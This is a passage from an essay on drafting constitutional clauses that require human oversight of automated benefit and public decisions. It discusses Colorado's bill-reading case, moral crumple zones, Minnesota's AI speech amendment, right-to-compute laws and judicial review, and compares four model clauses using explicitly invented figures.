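The delay did less harm than it might have because the European Court of Human Rights held in 2007 that the European Convention protects email, and Dutch judges can test statutes against the Convention. The old Article 13 gave people too little protection, but other law could supply the rest. A constitutional duty to have officials decide every claim would require too much, and no statute could reduce it.

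Drafters can reduce the risk by fixing the aim and leaving the method open. A 2026 proposal in New Hampshire, summarised in Citizens Count's *CACR 31 (2026)* (2026), would have written hand-counting of ballots into the state constitution, but the state's House killed it in March. If the aim was a result that people can check, a hand count of a random sample would achieve it while still letting machines count the ballots. California's rule that a bill must be online for 72 hours before the vote gives members time to consider it without prescribing how they read it. For benefits, a drafter could require human review only for decisions that hurt the claimant, since a claimant like Joan Pettifer gains nothing when a clerk delays a payment that the software has already granted.

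### The clerk who takes the blame

Computers in the Colorado Senate pronounced every word of a bill, and three judges thought that satisfied the constitutional requirement to read it. Justice Monica Márquez wrote in dissent that to read a bill is to say it aloud, and that the constitution does not require a human voice. An agency that wants to save money will look for a similar interpretation of its duty to provide human oversight, most obviously that a clerk who confirms 400 files a day is enough.

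That leaves Joan unprotected and exposes the clerk. He is in what Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who they said had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had also faulted Uber for weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Vasquez was partly to blame, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works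 without their help, as her job required.

A constitutional clause requiring an official to decide each case could make things worse for the clerk given that job. The agency would need a clerk's name on each file, and after a scandal that clerk would be the obvious person to blame. The managers who set the quota could argue that the constitution made the decision the clerk's responsibility.

The clause might also help a clerk whom the constitution requires to decide cases himself. He can tell his manager that nobody can decide 400 cases in a day, and his union can repeat it in court. How much this helps him depends on whether judges have a measurable standard to apply. The Colorado majority refused to specify how the Senate should read its bills, and an agency that lost a similar case could lower the quota to 300 and wait for the next lawsuit. A clause would be easier to enforce if it required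 the authority to give the official enough time, the full file and the power to refuse, and to prove that it had done so.

Under Article 34 of Germany's Basic Law, the state is in principle liable when an official breaches a duty towards a member of the public, and it can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence. An oversight clause could adopt the same rule, so that people harmed by a decision could sue the state and officials would not have to pay damages for a brief lapse in attention.

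### What a ban seems to permit

Lawyers often read a ban on one thing as permission for similar things. If the constitution forbids decisions made by software alone, an agency's lawyer will argue that the drafters considered human involvement and thought a little was enough. A court that might once have derived a stricter duty from human dignity or due process could then conclude that the specific clause settles the question.

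New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how employers can use a legal boundary between automated and human decisions. The law requires employers to publish independent bias audits of their tools. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule people. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from 18. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others broke the law and how many had decided that their recruiters were involved enough for it not to apply.

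In Europe, the CJEU closed much of the same gap when it ruled in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be a decision, 28 years after the EU first wrote "solely" into its data protection law. Drafters can avoid such a delay by covering decisions that rest "wholly or mainly" on software, or by borrowing the Council of Europe's phrase for decisions that AI has "substantially informed". Agencies will still argue about "mainly", but they will have to produce figures on how often officials depart from the software's result.

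The clause could state that nothing in it permits automation that other constitutional rights forbid. The Ninth Amendment to the US Constitution is a precedent. In 1789 opponents of a bill of rights feared that listing some rights would imply that people had no others, so the amendment provides that the list does not deny the rights it leaves out. Courts have rarely based a judgment on it, so the remedy is weak, but similar wording would at least deprive an agency's lawyer of the easy argument that the clause permits any automation it does not forbid.

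### Words that catch too much

In March 2026 a bipartisan group of Minnesota legislators proposed excluding AI from the state's constitutional right to free speech. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026) would have added a sentence under which the right to speak, write and publish "does not apply to artificial intelligence", a term the bill does not define.

The sentence changes nothing if read narrowly, because the existing article gives the right to "all persons" and no court has held that a program is a person. A broad reading would remove protection from anything a person writes with the help of AI. If Joan used a chatbot to turn her notes into an angry letter to the newspaper about her agency, an official could argue that the state constitution no longer protected the letter.

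Critics expected the broad reading. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* that John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, argued that AI is a tool for expression, like a printing press or a camera, and that its users keep their rights. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the amendment would reduce people's liberties, while state constitutions usually add to them.

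Senator Erin Maye Quade, a sponsor, replied that AI programs are not people. She wanted to stop companies from claiming constitutional protection for chatbots that harm children, and cited the lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide, in which Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. A federal court rejected that argument, and the parties later settled. But Minnesota cannot change the federal constitution, which would go on protecting companies as much as it does now. It would also protect Joan's letter, so critics of the state amendment probably overstate the damage as well.

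In June 2026, LegiPlex's tracking page, *Minnesota Senate Bill SF4114* (2026), still showed no step after the bill's introduction. Other bills in the same package needed no constitutional amendment, including one that would have required businesses to tell people when they were dealing with an AI agent and offer them a human instead.

Clauses on human decisions run the same risk. "No machine shall decide about a person" would cover a parking barrier, and Zurich's rejected proposal for a right not to be judged by a machine was even broader. Critics in Chile fear that vague wording about the brain will hamper medical research. Officials who fear a lawsuit may stop harmless uses long before any judge rules, even if defenders are right that judges rarely read a text so foolishly.

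Narrowing the text can also leave out people who need protection. Zurich's parliament limited its version to decisions that restrict fundamental rights, which probably excluded people like Joan. Describing who acts and what happens to the person is safer than naming a technology. "A public authority may not stop a payment that someone lives on" does not cover parking barriers, and it will mean the same in thirty years, even if nobody uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" by then.

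### When opponents write the clause

A two-thirds majority can entrench any policy. In 2011 Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority to pass a constitution that requires the same majority to change basic rules on subjects such as pensions and family taxation. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutions, warned that the more policies a simple majority cannot change, the less future elections will matter.

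Opponents of AI regulation in the United States have begun to claim constitutional protection for computing. Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), but it is only an ordinary statute. The enacted text, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), requires restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and "narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". ALEC Action, which campaigns for such laws, argues in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that they shift the burden from citizens to the government, which must justify each new rule.

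As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone who used AI to run critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test every year whether they could carry on without it. The enacted text replaced these duties with a risk management policy, which operators have to write only after the system is running. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained*, a defence of these laws, cites Montana as a state that kept safeguards such as risk policies and human oversight. The Act no longer requires human oversight, though the frameworks that operators must consider do discuss it.

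Montana can still tell its own benefits agency to have an official check each file. But if the agency hired a company to find fraud and a regulator required that company to employ human reviewers, the regulator might have to prove under the Act that the rule was necessary. The legislature could still impose such a rule by passing another statute.

A proposed amendment to the New Hampshire constitution would have closed that route. The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR 6* (2025) would have guaranteed individuals free use of computing resources and barred any law that imposed "restrictions, or limitations that unreasonably burden this right". A House committee voted 17 to 0 against it. According to the committee's report in the General Court's record, members feared that the undefined terms would lead to extensive litigation and hinder the protection of children online, and that a constitutional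 text would be exceedingly difficult to update. The House killed the proposal by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025).

Two months later the same House passed a right to compute as an ordinary statute, after another committee had backed it 15 to 0. The House evidently objected only to making the right so hard to change. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) records that the state Senate sent the bill to interim study in May. By August, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* had come out of committee but not yet passed the House. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported a similar bill in South Dakota and a failed one in Idaho.

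A legislature can also try to entrench a right without a constitutional amendment. Montana's Act declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression already "embody" a fundamental right to use computing tools. Judges need not accept this reading, but if they did, a later legislature could not remove the right simply by repealing the Act.

Supporters of oversight would probably gain little by leaving constitutions alone to avoid inviting rival clauses. New Hampshire's proposal was not a response to any oversight clause, and companies can already invoke property and free speech against regulation. Careful wording helps more. A clause that binds only public authorities, and private firms when they exercise public power, is unlikely to conflict with a right to own computers. If it also explicitly covers contractors, an agency cannot escape it by outsourcing the scoring.

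### Who has the last word

Colorado's judges split four to three over the word "read", and Michigan's split four to three over whether victims of the MiDAS system could seek damages. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron emphasizes such votes in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He argues that people who take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights require. Judges disagree too, and like parliaments they settle the matter by counting votes. Where a democracy works reasonably well, he sees no good reason for the votes of a few judges to override those of representatives whom every citizen had an equal say in choosing.

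Waldron also rejects the comparison with Ulysses. The sailors had a simple order to follow, but a court has to work out what a "human decision" means for software the drafters never imagined. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he describes a woman who settles on a strict religious faith after long doubt, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. When her doubts return and she asks for the key, the friend does not obviously respect her by refusing. She has changed her mind or wants to think again, which is different from giving in to a craving, and a later parliament may be in the same position.

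Defenders of precommitment reply that a majority that removes officials to close a deficit does resemble Ulysses, because it may have no considered view about rights. Claimants also have little influence in a parliament, so they may not get the fair hearing that Waldron's argument depends on.

The reply works well against a government that stops benefits based on a name and a birthday. It works much less well once software makes only one mistake in 10,000 decisions. People who care about claimants can then disagree in good faith about whether an official should still examine each case, and their answer may change with next year's figures. Court rulings can also come late or become outdated. The Colorado ruling came two years after the computers were no longer in use, and the French judges' 2018 ban on systems that revise their own rules already does not cover most language models.

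The Colorado majority tried to limit its role by ruling on one day's events and leaving the Senate to choose a lawful method. Márquez objected that the ruling left the Senate without guidance and cast doubt on earlier laws. Agencies would have the same complaint if a court ruled on human oversight without explaining the rule. But a court that set staffing levels would be taking over the ministry's job.

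A drafter can instead let parliament override the clause. Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a legislature declare that a statute will operate despite certain rights. The declaration must be express, and it expires after five years unless renewed. An oversight clause with such an override would force a minister to ask parliament openly for the power to stop disability benefits without an official's involvement, and to ask again after the next election. But the protection depends on how the majority uses the override. Quebec used Section 33 in 2019 to protect a ban on religious symbols for some public employees, and renewed it in 2024.

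### Four clauses for one benefit

These risks weigh differently on different kinds of clause. Four drafts cover most of the possibilities:

1. *A ban.* "No public authority may stop a benefit until an official has examined the case and decided it."
2. *Review on request.* "Anyone whose benefit an authority stops may have an official examine the case afresh."
3. *A named official.* "Each automated system has a senior official who answers for it publicly and can switch it off."
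4. *A principle.* "Decisions about individuals remain under effective human control. Statute shall provide the details."

In this example, where all the figures are invented, Joan's agency pays 100,000 people. Its present software stops 5,000 payments, 600 of them wrongly, and officials who examine a stopped case notice 40 per cent of the wrong stops. Only one in five claimants asks for a review, but reviewers correct every mistake because the claimant tells them what the file left out. Years later, better software still stops 5,000 payments, but only 50 of them wrongly.

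| Clause | Wrongful stops left now | Left with far better software | Work for officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 50 | None |
| Ban | 360 | 30 | 5,000 examinations |
| Review on request | 480 | 40 | 1,000 reviews |
| Named official | 600 until she finds a cause | 50 | Supervision and audits |
| Principle | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |

The ban protects Joan best today because she doesn't have to do anything. With the better software, officials examine 5,000 files to spare twenty people. At forty minutes a file, this takes about two full-time officials, which a parliament might well think worth paying for. The officials would also restore about 50 payments that the software had rightly stopped, so total errors would rise, but the added errors would cost the state money and leave nobody without an income.

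That result depends on the word "stop", because the scope of a ban matters more than its strictness. If the clause required an official to decide every claim, the same officials would also examine nearly 95,000 payments that the software had rightly continued. If they wrongly ended one in a hundred, a clause meant to protect claimants would leave about 950 of them without money.

Review on request does better than the ban once more than 40 per cent of wronged claimants ask for it. A letter that names the warehouse job would encourage them to ask, and so would a rule that payment continues until the reviewer has finished. Without these additions, the clause mostly helps people who are well enough to write letters. The clause remains suitable as the software improves, since the number of reviews is likely to fall.

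The named official can do little for Joan this month, but once she learns of the false match, she can correct the rule for everyone. She is also the safeguard whose value depends least on the software's error rate, because a government can misuse even software that never errs. The clause puts responsibility above the clerk's level if the text specifies the official's rank and powers. Otherwise the agency could appoint a junior employee to take the blame.

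The principle is the least likely to become outdated, but it is also the least useful in court because "effective human control" could mean any of the other three, and a ministry would probably choose the cheapest. The principle's second sentence matters more than its first because it determines who decides what that phrase requires.

### Details for later, and a date to look again

Many constitutions leave a matter to be regulated "by law", which Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg call constitutional deferral in *Deciding Not to Decide* (2011). Deferral lets drafters avoid a dispute that could block the whole constitution, and it keeps them from fixing an answer before they know enough to choose a good one. Both reasons fit automated decisions well, since the software keeps changing.

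Deferring to legislation also returns the subject to the ordinary majority that the clause was meant to restrain, and that majority may do nothing. Chile's bill on brain activity, for example, has stalled.

South Africa's 1996 constitution put pressure on parliament to legislate. It gives everyone a right to lawful, reasonable and fair administrative action, and it required parliament to pass an act on that right within three years. A provisional version of the right applied in the meantime. The president signed the act in February 2000, just within the deadline. A clause for Joan could provide that no disability benefit stops without an official's examination until parliament has legislated on human control. A ministry that disliked the interim rule would have a reason to bring in a bill, and claimants would be protected while they waited.

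A review date addresses the opposite problem, a text that stays in force too long. Switzerland's constitution lets the federal government levy its income tax and value added tax only until the end of 2035, and voters last extended that permission in 2018. Politicians have to make the case again each time, although they have always won. France has also kept extending its temporary experiment with crowd-scanning cameras, so a date alone rarely ends anything a government wants to keep.

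An oversight clause is in a different position, because governments may want to get rid of it. If it lapsed automatically after ten years, a minister who disliked it would only have to block its renewal, and the date might fall in the middle of a budget crisis. It would be safer to keep the clause in force by default and let parliament amend it by an ordinary majority during one year in every ten. Before that year began, an independent body would have to check a random sample of decisions made with and without officials, and publish the error rates for each. Claimants' organisations such as Germany's VdK would then have time to argue about the figures.
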